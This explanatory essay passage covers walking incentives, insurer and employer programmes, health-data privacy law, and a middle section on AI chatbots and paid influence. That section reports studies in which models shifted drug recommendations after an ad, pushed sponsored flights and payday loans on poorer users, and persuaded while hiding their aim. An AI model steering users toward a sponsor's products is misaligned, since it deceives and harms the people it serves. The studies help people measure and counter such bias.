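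A large effect can also be bad for the person nudged. In the study at the top of Replication Index's ranking, a cafeteria served bigger portions on some days, and customers ate more on those days. The effect size of 3.08 is partly an artifact of how it was measured, but the effect on calories in the whole meal was about 0.80. The study counts as evidence that nudging works because customers did what the researchers predicted, whether or not they wanted to eat more.

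### Paying people to walk

Payments have larger effects. Salmani, Prapavessis and colleagues (2025), in *Financial incentives for physical activity in adults*, reviewed 29 trials with 9,604 participants and a median payment of $1.19 a day. In programmes shorter than six months, payment raised daily steps by 0.52 standard deviations, which they estimated at 1,000 steps or more. After payment stopped, the difference was 0.20 standard deviations, and the true effect could be close to zero. Only three of the eight trials that kept measuring found a lasting benefit, and they followed people for about seven weeks on average. Of the 29 trials, only BE ACTIVE, published by Fanaroff and colleagues in 2024, ran for at least 24 weeks and kept measuring activity afterwards. The review therefore provides little evidence about whether people stay more active after a long programme ends.

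A trial with 180 overweight American veterans had a similar result. *Effect of Gamification With and Without Financial Incentives to Increase Physical Activity* describes a step game with support from family or friends. The game added roughly 1,200 steps a day when it was combined with money that participants lost if they missed their goals. Afterwards the difference fell to 564 steps and was no longer statistically significant. Without the money, the game had no significant effect.

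Game features may have a larger effect in other settings. *Impact of Gamification in Behaviour Change Intervention* (2026) describes a trial of the YuLife app, which employers provide with group insurance. The researchers randomly assigned 1,288 people to versions with and without game features and adjusted the rewards so that payments were comparable. The game features added about 470 to 630 steps a day at three, five and nine months, but the researchers used a one-sided significance test, which is easier to pass than the usual two-sided test.

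Researchers can test many designs at once in a "megastudy" to find out which work best. *Megastudies* describes one, published in 2021 by 30 scientists from 15 American universities, that tested more than 50 programmes to increase gym attendance among 61,293 members of a fitness chain. *A Crowdsourced Megastudy of 12 Digital Single-Session Interventions for Depression* reports that small rewards for returning after a missed workout did best, raising weekly visits by up to 27%. The figure for the best of 50 programmes is probably somewhat too high, for the same reason that the hospital's top-ranked patients were less needy than their scores suggested. Still, the design is appealing for users because it rewards them for coming back without punishing them for missing a day.

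A larger trial of rewards ran in Wolverhampton, England, in 2023. Every participant got an app and, if they needed one, a free fitness tracker. For five months, three groups could also earn low, medium or high rewards for meeting activity and diet goals, while a fourth earned nothing for meeting them. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Annex A* (2025) reports that the planned analysis, which left out days when people wore the tracker for less than six hours, showed no significant effect on activity. The evaluators had already concluded that this rule excluded good data. When they included those days, the rewards added 256 steps and 1.93 minutes of exercise a day.

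The evaluators agreed on this change before they could see the final month's data, so they did not choose it for its better result. But the rewards may have made people more careful about recording short walks they would have taken anyway. The effect also did not grow steadily with the size of the reward. Medium rewards added 736 steps, while low rewards added 106 and high rewards reduced steps by 4, and neither of these last two changes was significant. If money got people walking, it is hard to see why the largest payments had no significant effect.

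Even a real increase in steps may not bring the health benefits people expect. *Effect of Behaviorally Designed Gamification With Social Incentives on Lifestyle Modification* describes a year-long trial of games meant to increase steps among people with poorly controlled diabetes. Games based on support or competition raised activity, but weight and blood sugar improved in every group, including the control group. People with diabetes presumably care more about those health outcomes than about their step counts.

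### Do rewards reach inactive people?

A fixed target can reward people for walks they would take anyway. The 58-year-old's insurer gives points for days with 8,000 steps. A neighbour who always walks 9,000 earns them without changing anything, while the 58-year-old could go from 4,000 steps a day to 7,000 and earn nothing.

Seoul's city programme gave residents points worth 200 won (about 20 US cents) for each day they walked at least 7,000 steps. In March 2022, the city doubled the points for a week to encourage less active participants. Joo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Physical Activity Among Individuals With Low Engagement Through Double-Point Incentives*, studied the 27,833 participants who had been reaching the target on fewer than three days a week. Only 13.7% of them reached it on three or more days during the double-point week, and they had already been averaging 6,769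 steps a day, just short of the target. The rest fell from an average of 2,232 steps to 1,213, so the whole group's average fell from 2,857 to 2,244.

That doesn't mean double points put people off, because many participants had probably stopped wearing their trackers, and the study had no control group to show what would have happened without the offer. The share of people reaching the target on a given day rose by about eight percentage points when the week began, but half of those who improved were back to their old level within three weeks.

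Other programmes seem to have helped inactive people most. In Wolverhampton, the rewards added 444 steps a day for people from more deprived areas and 285 for those who had been inactive, though the department did not adjust these figures for the number of subgroups it tested. In Singapore, the less active group also gained more from nudges.

Results from Canada's Carrot Rewards app appear to show the same on a far larger scale. The app paid users about four Canadian cents a day for meeting personal step goals. *Can fitness apps work long term?* (Nguyen, Faulkner and colleagues, 2025) followed 516,818 users in Ontario. After one year they walked 464 more steps a day than at the start, and after two years they walked 242 more. By the end of the second year, people who had started below 5,000 steps a day were walking 1,986 more, while those who had started above 10,000 were walking 3,969 fewer.

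Some of that pattern would appear even if the app did nothing, because the study grouped people by a week or two of steps at the start. Someone who usually walks 5,500 steps a day but had a cold that week might record 4,000, be classed as inactive, and appear to gain 1,500 by recovering. Someone who had just been on a walking holiday would show a loss. Nguyen and colleagues had no control group to separate this from the effect of the app, and many users had dropped out by the second year. However, users with longer exposure to the payments were walking 758 more steps a day at two years, which suggests that the payments had some effect. The app also attracted people with lower incomes than Ontarians in general, which is unusual for a fitness product. I would guess this is because the reward is worth more to them.

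Before-and-after figures from insurers need the same caution. In *The impact of short-term incentives on physical activity* (2019), Hajat, Hasan and colleagues, who worked for the insurer Vitality, studied 11,881 of its British members before and after it introduced weekly rewards. The least active third went from 8.5 active days a year to 47.1, and the most active third from 131.7 to 153.7. The abstract gives the first increase as 554%, but it is 454%. The least active members gained more days than the most active, but some of them would have become more active without the rewards.

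McCarthy, Potts and Fisher (2024), in *Tracked Physical Activity Levels Before and After a Change in Incentive Strategy*, show that comparing activity shortly before and after a change in rewards can be misleading. When the British app BetterPoints replaced its guaranteed daily points with lottery tickets, average activity rose from 138 to 156 minutes a week, a highly significant change. Eight weeks later, the median user recorded no activity. The researchers might have concluded that lotteries work better if they had looked only at the weeks around the change.

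A British health insurer tested personal step targets as an alternative to fixed ones, using 714 members who had recorded little activity. For six weeks, members could earn a £5 voucher each week they collected 12 points. Some had to meet the standard step thresholds, while others started with lower ones that rose as they succeeded. According to the AEA RCT Registry, where economists register trials, members with personal targets and a bonus met the weekly goal more often but did not walk detectably more. Their goal was easier, so they could earn more vouchers for the same amount of walking, and judging the scheme only by goals met would have made it look successful.

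The trial's registration also weakens its evidence. *Personalised Step Thresholds and Physical Activity Incentives* (Costa-Font, 2025), the original registry entry, dates from about a year after the trial ended. It lists a sample of 20,200 people and daily steps as a primary outcome. A revision in February 2026 cut the listed sample to 714 and made steps a secondary outcome. The revision may just correct a careless entry, but researchers register trials in advance to prevent doubt about such changes.

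### Faked steps, compulsion and sore knees

Trackers infer steps from movement, so people can earn steps without walking by shaking a phone or clipping a tracker to a dog. It is hard to say how common this is. Nguyen and colleagues excluded days with more than 40,000 steps, which removes implausible totals but doesn't catch a user who shakes her phone to get from 6,500 steps to 7,000. A cluster of days just above the target could come from cheating or from honest users who take a late walk to earn their points. Heart-rate data could help to distinguish the two, but it would give the payer more personal information.

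Compulsive exercise is harder to detect because it looks like success in trials that measure steps. A woman who feels unable to stop before 25,000 steps, even with an injured foot, raises the trial's average. The studies above provide little evidence on how often rewards or reminders encourage compulsive exercise. Researchers could start to investigate this by asking participants whether they feel able to skip a day.

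The limited evidence on injuries is mildly reassuring. The diabetes trial recorded one case of arthritic knee pain that may have come from extra activity, and the veterans' trial recorded no adverse events. But both trials were small, and Nguyen and colleagues did not monitor injuries among Carrot's half a million users.

The design of a reward can lead people to make an injury worse. In the British insurer's trial, some members earned an extra £15 if they met the goal in all six weeks. Someone whose knee started to hurt in the last week would have a strong reason to keep walking on it, because resting would lose them £20, including the bonus. The insurer could avoid this by letting members pause a streak when they are hurt.

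## What changes when an advertiser, insurer or employer pays?

When a third party pays, suggestions tend to shift towards what benefits that party, often without looking wrong. In a November 2026 experiment, a labelled drug advertisement raised the share of AI answers choosing the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%. Insurers' and employers' interests are closer to the user's than an advertiser's are, because they gain if she stays well. But an insurer can also gain by attracting healthier customers or refusing to pay for care.

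### A drug advertisement before the question

Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York published the experiment in *The Lancet Digital Health*. According to Shryock (2026), in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*, they tested 12 models, from companies including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, on 33 physician-written clinical cases. They presented the cases either alone or straight after a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement, and changed nothing else. They collected 258,559 responses.

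In the main experiment in Jeannot's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (2026), the models had to choose one of four drugs. The advertisement described its product without asking for a recommendation. In four combinations of model and case, the share of answers choosing the advertised drug rose from 0% to 100%. Two of these combinations involved dapagliflozin for heart failure.

The effect varied a lot between developers. Advertising moved all three Gemini models by more than 20 percentage points and OpenAI's models by 3 to 18. It had no clear effect on the three most advanced Claude models in the study, so models don't have to be this susceptible. The team tested versions from February 2026, and all three companies have released newer ones since.

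A user would have little chance of noticing the shift. Suppose four drugs would all suit the 58-year-old's blood pressure, and an advertisement makes the chatbot more likely to recommend one of them. Neither her doctor nor a researcher checking the answer against clinical guidelines would find anything wrong with it. The influence would be visible only across many answers, and she sees only one. Reliably detecting a rise from 35% to 47.6% would take roughly 240 answers with the advertisement and 240 without.

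The models' explanations did little to help her either. In a subset of free-text answers, only 29.9% mentioned the advertisement, with rates from 5% for GPT-4.1 to 56% for Claude Opus 4.6. Answers that chose the advertised drug repeated 52.7% of the advertisement's claims, compared with 19.4% in other answers, so she could easily mistake a sales argument for a medical reason. The models' stated confidence stayed the same.

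Omar and colleagues found no clear increase in recommendations of unsupported supplements or clearly inferior drugs as a result of advertising. They did not examine prescriptions, patients' decisions, costs or health. A shift among acceptable drugs could still matter to a patient, because the drugs may differ in price and side effects, and companies mostly advertise drugs that are still under patent. But nobody yet knows how often such a shift in recommendations changes what patients take. The experiment used one advertisement and one question per conversation, and did not test specialised medical tools.

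Drug marketing can also influence a model's recommendations when the conversation contains no advertisements. *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots* (Wanjek, 2026) describes a study in *Nature Health* in which five leading models favoured familiar drug brands over products with the same active ingredient. Their choices often differed from what doctors prescribe and, in a simulation, would have substantially raised costs. A likely reason is that heavily promoted brands appear more often in the text models learn from. If so, a chatbot's recommendations could still reflect past drug marketing even if the company bans all advertising from it.

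The wording of a question can also draw out weak recommendations. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) put 19 mental health cases to 41 models, collecting 35,055 responses, and asked 29 of the models to rate long lists of medicines, therapies, procedures and apps for the same cases. The models mostly recommended options they rated well. But when asked about one type of treatment, such as apps, they more often named options they rated below zero, usually with conditions attached. The study had no right answers by design, so it cannot show how many recommendations were bad. It does suggest that the 58-year-old would get a better answer by asking what might help her sleep than by asking which sleep app to get.

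### What ChatGPT's advertising rules allow

In January 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* that it would test advertisements on its free and cheapest paid plans. It said it would label the advertisements, place them below the chatbot's answers and not let them influence those answers. It also said it would not show advertisements near sensitive or regulated topics, including health and mental health. OpenAI says it does not use connected health data to target advertising.

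Under these rules, the 58-year-old should not see a drug advertisement beside a question about her blood pressure, and no advertiser's text should reach the model before it answers. Omar's experiment therefore shows what could go wrong if an advertisement got into the material the model reads, for example through a sponsored web page, rather than how ChatGPT is supposed to work.

The rules leave some room for interpretation. She might ask which running shoes are best for a sore knee, which is a question about both health and shopping. OpenAI also wrote the rules itself and can change them, and it has money at stake. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that ChatGPT's advertising reached an annual rate of about $100 million within six weeks. Other companies face the same pressure. Quartz reports that Microsoft's Copilot has carried sponsored content from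 the beginning, and Google has signalled that Gemini will eventually carry advertising too.

### Assistants told to favour a sponsor

Besides showing advertisements, a provider can instruct its assistant to favour whoever is paying. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking site. Each model could recommend a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. Its instructions encouraged but did not require it to favour the sponsoring airlines. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%.

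On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. This difference helps poorer users, but it also means the models used personal details to estimate who could afford a worse deal. When Maier and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising the user's stated wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased sponsored recommendations by about 80 percentage points. Raising the site's commission from 1% to 20% changed them by at most 7 points. A health assistant with access to someone's records and spending would have far more information for such estimates than a line about income provides.

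Wu and colleagues also tested a case where the sponsored product was likely to harm the user. A person short of money asked for help, and the sponsors were payday lenders. GPT-5.1 recommended the loans 71% of the time. In the replication, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted a payday lender in all 200 trials, and ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did so in 958 of 1,000. Advertising did not clearly increase bad recommendations in the drug study, perhaps because Omar's models were only shown an advertisement, while the models in the loan tests were told to promote the sponsors.

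None of these experiments involved a real customer. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 frequent readers of e-books choose one to receive, using either a search page or a chatbot based on one of five leading models. They secretly designated a random fifth of the catalogue as "sponsored", so someone choosing without any steering would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

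| How the site promoted sponsored books | Readers who chose one | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

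Putting sponsored books first made little difference, but having the chatbot argue for them had a large effect. Most readers did not notice the steering. The detection score is the share of the books a reader named as promoted that actually were promoted, and readers who noticed no steering score zero.

The readers don't seem to have ended up with books they disliked, since those in every group were about equally likely to keep their book when offered a dollar instead. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had used a persuasive chatbot. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so these were no worse on average than the rest, whereas a real sponsor might pay to promote a product that wouldn't sell on its merits.

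### Asking for a comparison

The flight experiments also suggest a free defence, which is for users to add a short request to their message. Maier and colleagues tested four such requests, one at a time, and counted how often the models still recommended the sponsored flight.

| Request added by the user | Ten open-weight models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |
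| Pick the cheapest acceptable flight and don't discuss sponsorship | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |

The open-weight models' baseline was 47%, 65% or 71%, depending on which AI model judged the same replies. The improvement appeared with all three judges.

Most of the improvement probably came from the second half of the request, which told the models to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, although the paper's title attributes it to the table. For the open-weight models, that instruction worked nearly as well without a table. Maier and colleagues did not test a table alone or try any of the requests on the payday loans.

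A traveller can ask for the cheapest flight because she knows what she wants. For a blood pressure drug, the 58-year-old would have to weigh price against side effects and her other medicines, and she may not know enough to tell the chatbot how to choose. She could still ask it to list all the suitable drugs, including generics, with their prices and drawbacks. But the flight models were given every price, whereas a chatbot making this list might leave out a drug or repeat an advertiser's claim, so she could ask her pharmacist to check it.

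### Is ChatGPT bad at selling?

Some evidence suggests that ordinary chatbots rarely urge people to buy. *ChatGPT Can't Sell* (Tannenbaum, 2026), by a researcher at a company that monitors how chatbots present brands, examined old conversations with OpenAI's models. Among 279 first replies to people asking what to buy, 22.6% used words of recommendation and none used phrases such as "add to cart" or "book a demo". In newer answers from GPT-5.4, such phrases appeared for 9.5% of prompts with words like "buy" or "order" and almost never for other prompts.

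Counting phrases is a poor way to measure persuasion. The chatbot in the e-book experiment could nearly triple how often people chose sponsored books without a checkout button, and a single sentence praising one drug could also influence a choice without one. Tannenbaum acknowledges that the counts don't measure successful selling, and argues that a reluctance to push for a sale can be good for buyers.

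Tannenbaum also gave a small model, GPT-5 nano, five invented shopping problems under two sets of instructions. It proposed a concrete next step in all five as a sales representative, but in only two as a general assistant. In each role it clearly chose the right product in only three, and it sometimes made offers that its instructions didn't support. Five cases are too few to establish much, but the results fit those of the larger studies. An assistant that seems reserved by default can start selling when its provider changes a few lines of instructions, and the user won't see the change.

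### The insurer's best case

An insurer is more likely than an advertiser to share the 58-year-old's interests. An insurer that pays her hospital bills saves money if she avoids a stroke, so it has a reason to remind her to take a cheap generic pill that no drug company would advertise. It also has a reason to pay her to walk, and such payments raise step counts while they last.

This argument is strongest if she stays with the same insurer for many years. A prevention programme might cost $150 per member now and save $400 in claims five years later. If everyone stays, the insurer gains $250 per member, ignoring interest. If a fifth of the members leave each year, only about a third remain after five years, so the insurer expects to save $131 and loses $19. The members benefit just as much, but most of the savings go to their next insurers. With figures like these, an insurer would prefer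 programmes that pay off quickly, such as preventing a second hospital admission. A national health service that covers people for life doesn't have this problem.

Rewards for exercise can also make money without making anyone healthier, because they attract people who are already fit. *Fitness Memberships and Favorable Selection in Medicare Advantage Plans* (Cooper and Trivedi, 2012) studied 11 private plans for older Americans that added gym membership. The share of new members who reported excellent or very good health was about 6 percentage points higher than among earlier members, a bigger difference than in similar plans without the benefit. A points scheme with a fixed step target probably also attracts fit people, and someone with bad knees might choose another plan.

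Regulators can weaken this incentive by paying insurers more for sicker members, as the US government does for these plans. But the adjustment is imperfect, and an insurer that can read watch data may know things about its members' health that the payment formula leaves out.

### When care costs money

An insurer's interests differ most from a patient's when the patient is ill and needs expensive treatment. Medicare, the US government's insurance programme for older people, pays private insurers a set amount per member, so an insurer keeps more if it pays for less care. The best-known dispute over software in coverage decisions concerns nH Predict, which UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth used to estimate how long a patient would need care, such as a nursing home stay, after leaving hospital.

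In November 2023, the families of two members who had died sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota. They allege that it used the nH Predict software in place of doctors' judgment and stopped paying for care that patients still needed. According to their complaint, the company told staff to keep nursing home stays within 1% of the length the software predicted. If that is true, staff were using the average stay of similar patients as a limit for each new patient, so someone recovering slowly from a broken hip would lose cover because other people had recovered faster.

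UnitedHealth denies that the nH Predict software makes coverage decisions. It says the software is a guide that helps staff, patients and families plan care, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan. A forecast used this way could serve patients well. Many people would rather recover at home than in an institution, and a family that knows roughly when to expect someone back can get the house ready.

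The complaint's most quoted claim is that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, which the families base on the share of appealed denials that were overturned. This overstates what the figure can show, because people who appeal probably have unusually strong cases, and many of the other denials may have been correct. The complaint also says that only about 0.2% of members appeal. At that rate, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals, and 18 would succeed. The other 9,980 denials would stand, including any that were wrong, and the insurer would keep the money. A low appeal rate therefore gives the insurer little financial reason to look for mistakes.

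In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims, mainly because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the families continue with two, for breach of contract and breach of the duty to act in good faith. He did not decide whether UnitedHealth had done what the families allege.

### Employers

An employer that pays for a wellness programme hopes for lower insurance costs and fewer sick days. In the United States, many employers pay much of their workers' medical costs, which could give them the same reason as an insurer to keep people well. Large randomised trials have found little evidence that these programmes achieve these aims.

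Song and Baicker (2019), in *Effect of a Workplace Wellness Program on Employee Health and Economic Outcomes*, followed nearly 33,000 employees of an American warehouse retailer. After 18 months, the share of employees who said they exercised regularly was 8.3 percentage points higher at sites with the programme than at sites without it. Blood pressure, other clinical measures, medical spending and absence from work did not differ significantly.

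In *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?* (2019), Jones, Molitor and Reif describe a similar trial with nearly 5,000 University of Illinois employees. After more than two years, they found no significant effect on medical spending, productivity or employees' own reports of their health. The people who joined already had lower medical bills than those who didn't, so an employer that only compared the two groups would conclude that its programme worked. An employer might also be content with a programme that mainly attracts and keeps healthy workers, but that would do nothing for the rest.

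### Does it help to tell people?

Disclosure is the most common remedy for a conflict of interest, but its effect can depend heavily on what is disclosed. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a government policy. Without a label, the chatbot moved people's views by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. A prominent label identifying it as AI made no difference (13.1 points), probably because at least 98% of every group already knew it was AI. A third group also saw the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to hide its aim. Their views moved by 6.3 points, about half as much.

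The "Sponsored" labels in the e-book experiment had less effect, lowering the choice of promoted books from 61.2% to 55.5%. Chance could explain that drop, although the data are also consistent with a true fall of about 12 points. The subjects differed, but the content of the disclosures may explain part of the gap. Readers who see the chatbot's instructions learn that it has been told to influence them and conceal it, while those who see "Sponsored" learn only that someone paid. Even with the instructions disclosed, half of the effect remained. A drug company would be unlikely to volunteer such a disclosure, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr conclude that these disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

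Disclosure can also make the advice itself worse. For *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked volunteers to guess the value of coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance, with suggestions from advisers who had studied it up close. Advisers who earned more when the guesses were accurate suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more when the guesses were high suggested about $20 if the guessers didn't know this, and about $24 if they did. The guessers discounted the advice, but not by enough, and they guessed less accurately with the disclosure than without it.

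The advisers may have exaggerated because they expected people to discount their advice, or because they felt that a warning had freed them to push harder. A chatbot could also come to push harder, even without feelings, if it learns from sales. When "Sponsored" labels cut sales, it could shift to more persuasive wording that makes up the loss.

*The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) found that people can also feel pressure to follow advice they have just learned to distrust, because refusing it looks like an accusation. The pressure eased when people could decide in private or change their minds later. A chatbot's users can usually do both, so the pressure is probably milder for them than for a patient sitting opposite a doctor.

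### Keeping advertising away from advice

Separating paid content from advice is more promising than disclosure alone, because it limits what the payer can influence. In the e-book experiment, sponsored books that merely appeared first in the chat attracted only slightly more readers than chance, so moving the sponsor out of the conversation removed most of the effect. Omar and colleagues recommend keeping promotional material apart from clinical advice. In their study, the models responded to advertisements even though these were clearly marked, so a label isn't enough.

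Medical journals already have a stricter rule. As EBSCO points out, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors says that journals should not sell advertisements to run beside articles about the same product. EBSCO says that some AI tools for doctors now sell such placements. EBSCO has its own interest in the argument, because it sells subscription tools that compete with free, advertising-funded ones such as OpenEvidence. The rule is still sensible, because the makers of heart failure drugs most want to reach doctors who are reading about those drugs, which is when the doctors most need answers free of the makers' influence.

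Users can easily see whether advertisements are separate from answers on the screen, but not whether advertising influences the answers themselves. A company could keep advertisements in a box below the answer and still train its assistant to favor answers that lead to clicks on them. OpenAI's promise that advertisements don't influence answers would rule this out, but the 58-year-old has to take the company's word for it.

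Subscriptions remove the advertiser. But the provider still wants people to renew, and may flatter them or take up more of their time than they would like. Subscriptions also don't remove a model's bias toward famous brands. People who can't afford to subscribe would still get the advertising, and they may have the most to lose from buying an expensive drug when a generic would do.

She can't escape her insurer's influence this way either. She already pays it a premium, and the insurer still decides which treatments to cover.

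## Does control over personal data protect users?

Users who control their personal data can stop a company from sharing their health details with people they never meant to tell. This control does much less to ensure good advice, because software can keep data private and still optimize for something other than the user's interests. The privacy protection is also incomplete, because most people don't read the notices that explain their choices, and the main US health privacy law stops applying when records move from a hospital to a consumer app.

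### What a watch can give away

Software can infer much more from the 58-year-old's watch data than how she slept or how far she walked. In *Beyond Sensor Data*, Erturk, Kamran and colleagues (2025) describe a model developed at Apple that analyses a week of data on 27 measures, such as walking speed and resting heart rate. They trained it on data from 162,000 people and tested it on 57 health-related tasks. For example, models of this kind try to detect whether someone has smoked, is pregnant or takes a beta-blocker, a common drug for heart problems and high blood pressure.

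If the 58-year-old takes a beta-blocker, her fitness coach should know. The drug slows the heart, so a coach that didn't know might tell her to exercise at a heart rate she can't comfortably reach. But an advertiser or life insurer that learned she takes it could infer that she probably has a heart or blood pressure problem, whether or not she wanted them to know.

There is some evidence that such inferences improve advice. Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data*, trained a Google model on sensor data from five million people and gave its predictions to a health chatbot. Four clinicians rated the chatbot's summaries for 31 real people. They found these summaries more personal and safer than those it wrote when it was given the wearable data directly, and statistically no worse than those it wrote when it was given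 the people's actual measurements. On six of 30 prediction tasks, however, the model did no better than one that used only demographic data.

Relapse of a mental illness is harder to predict, and information about it is more sensitive. A phone can record how far someone travels, when they sleep and how often they call or text. *Digital phenotyping for mental health conditions*, a review, describes a study of schizophrenia in which changes in these patterns predicted relapse up to 72 hours ahead, and another in which phone data raised the accuracy of predictions to 73%. For bipolar disorder, *Optimizing Treatment Strategies in the Bipolar Disorder Spectrum With Classical AI Approaches* combines studies of relapse and readmission, some of which used national registers instead of phones. The average model would give a patient who relapsed a higher risk score than one who didn't about 71% of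 the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Even with these figures, most of the patients flagged can be false alarms. If 50 of 1,000 patients will relapse next month, software that correctly classifies 73% of those who will relapse and 73% of those who won't would flag about 37 of the 50, but also about 257 of the other 950. Only about one flagged patient in eight would relapse. *Digital and Immersive Technologies for Rehabilitation in Complex Psychosis* cautions that this sort of monitoring is not yet a validated early-warning system for psychosis.

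A clinic could still use the software well, since a needless phone call does little harm. But a company trying to avoid risky customers could use it too. The flagged patients relapse at two and a half times the average rate, so an insurer might profit from turning them all away, even though seven in eight would not relapse. Poor accuracy therefore limits the software's benefit to patients more than it limits an insurer's profit.

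### Following one heart-rate reading

Suppose the watch records a resting heart rate of 88, well above the 58-year-old's usual 70. The reading goes to the health app on her phone, then to ChatGPT, and from there it might reach an outside company.

| Where the reading is | Main rules in the United States | Main rules in the European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Watch maker or health app | The company's own promises, consumer protection law and some state laws | General data-protection law |
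| Consumer chatbot | The same | The same |
| Hospital or health insurer | HIPAA | General data-protection law and national health laws |
| Life insurer or advertiser | Consumer protection law, some state laws and rules for the industry | General data-protection law, with a legal basis for the new use |

HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, covers health insurers, most healthcare providers and the firms that process their data, so its protection depends on who holds the information. If a doctor copies a reading from a patient's phone into the hospital record, HIPAA protects that copy but not the same reading on the phone.

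The protection also ends when she sends her hospital records to an app for her own use. HIPAA usually doesn't cover chatbots, as Harvard Law Today's *Does HIPAA protect what you tell ChatGPT?* (2026) explains, and OpenAI says the law doesn't apply to ChatGPT Health. The company sells hospitals a separate product with HIPAA-compliant options, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care Without the Hospital*. The same reading could therefore have different legal protection in the two products.

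EPIC, an American privacy group, has republished a warning that records in ChatGPT Health come under OpenAI's terms, which the company can change at any time, and that people suing a user could obtain those records more easily than records held by a hospital. According to the warning, no federal rule like the one for hospitals stops OpenAI from selling a user's diagnosis to an advertiser. This is correct about HIPAA, the health privacy law that covers hospitals, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against a company that breaks its own privacy promises.

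Some states go further. Washington's My Health My Data Act, which took effect in March 2024, requires consent before a company collects or shares health data beyond what its service needs, and lets users sue. It also covers health information that a company infers from other data, such as a guess that the 58-year-old takes a beta-blocker. Nevada has a similar law, but users can't sue under it.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data held by companies as well as hospitals. A consumer app usually needs explicit consent to use health data, and consent to sleep coaching doesn't cover advertising. Users can ask for a copy of their data, have it deleted or move it to another service. The EU's highest court has interpreted "health data" broadly. In 2024 it ruled that the term includes the details customers enter when ordering medicines from an online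 pharmacy, even if the medicines don't need a prescription.

The European Health Data Space, a regulation the EU adopted in 2025, should give patients more control over their electronic records, including by letting them share records across borders and see who has looked at them. It is in force, but its main provisions don't start to apply until March 2027, so in late 2026 Europeans with smartwatches still rely mostly on the GDPR. The rules for prescriptions and patient summaries are due to apply from 2029, and those for test results and scans from 2031. The regulation will also let approved organisations use records for research unless patients opt out, but will forbid them to use the data for advertising or to set insurance terms.

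### When companies break their promises

In 2023 the FTC brought cases against GoodRx, which offers discounts on prescription drugs, and BetterHelp, which sells online therapy. Both cases involved health data outside HIPAA, as *The most honest health conversations* (2026) points out. The FTC alleged that BetterHelp had promised confidentiality and then shared users' mental health information for advertising, and it made similar allegations about GoodRx users' prescriptions. GoodRx paid a $1.5 million penalty and BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million. Neither admitted wrongdoing.

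The case over Flo, a period-tracking app, shows how such sharing can happen without the user noticing. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Amended Order re Post-Trial Motions* (2025), new users between 2016 and 2019 had to complete a short survey about their periods, their year of birth and whether they wanted to get pregnant. Flo had told them it would keep their health information confidential, but it had built in Facebook code that helps developers measure how people use their apps.

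Each time a user tapped "Next", Flo's code gave her answer a label, such as one for wanting to get pregnant, and passed it to the Facebook code, which sent it to Meta in a transfer that took microseconds. For questions about her periods, Meta learned only whether she knew the answer. But it also received her age, the app's estimate of where she was in her cycle, and identifiers that could link all this to her Facebook profile.

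In August 2025, a jury found that Meta had broken a California law against eavesdropping on confidential communications. Meta called the claims false and said its terms forbid developers to send it health data, according to MediaPost's *Meta Violated California Wiretap Law, Jury Finds*. The judge, James Donato, upheld the verdict. During the trial, he had told the users that their claim against Flo under California's medical confidentiality law seemed to have "an insurmountable problem", because the evidence didn't fit the law's definitions of a patient, a healthcare provider or medical information. Flo settled before he ruled on that claim, which probably would have failed.

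The users' lawyers want Meta to pay $5,000 for each class member, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Wants to Dodge Billions in Damages in Flo App Privacy Case* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Flo Privacy Suit May Cost Meta Billions as Judge Backs Users* (2025) reports that they estimate there could be 1.6 million claimants, so the total could be $8 billion. In June 2026, the *Frasco v. Flo Health Inc* page of Labaton Keller Sucharow, one of the users' law firms, listed $59.5 million in settlements but no sum from Meta.

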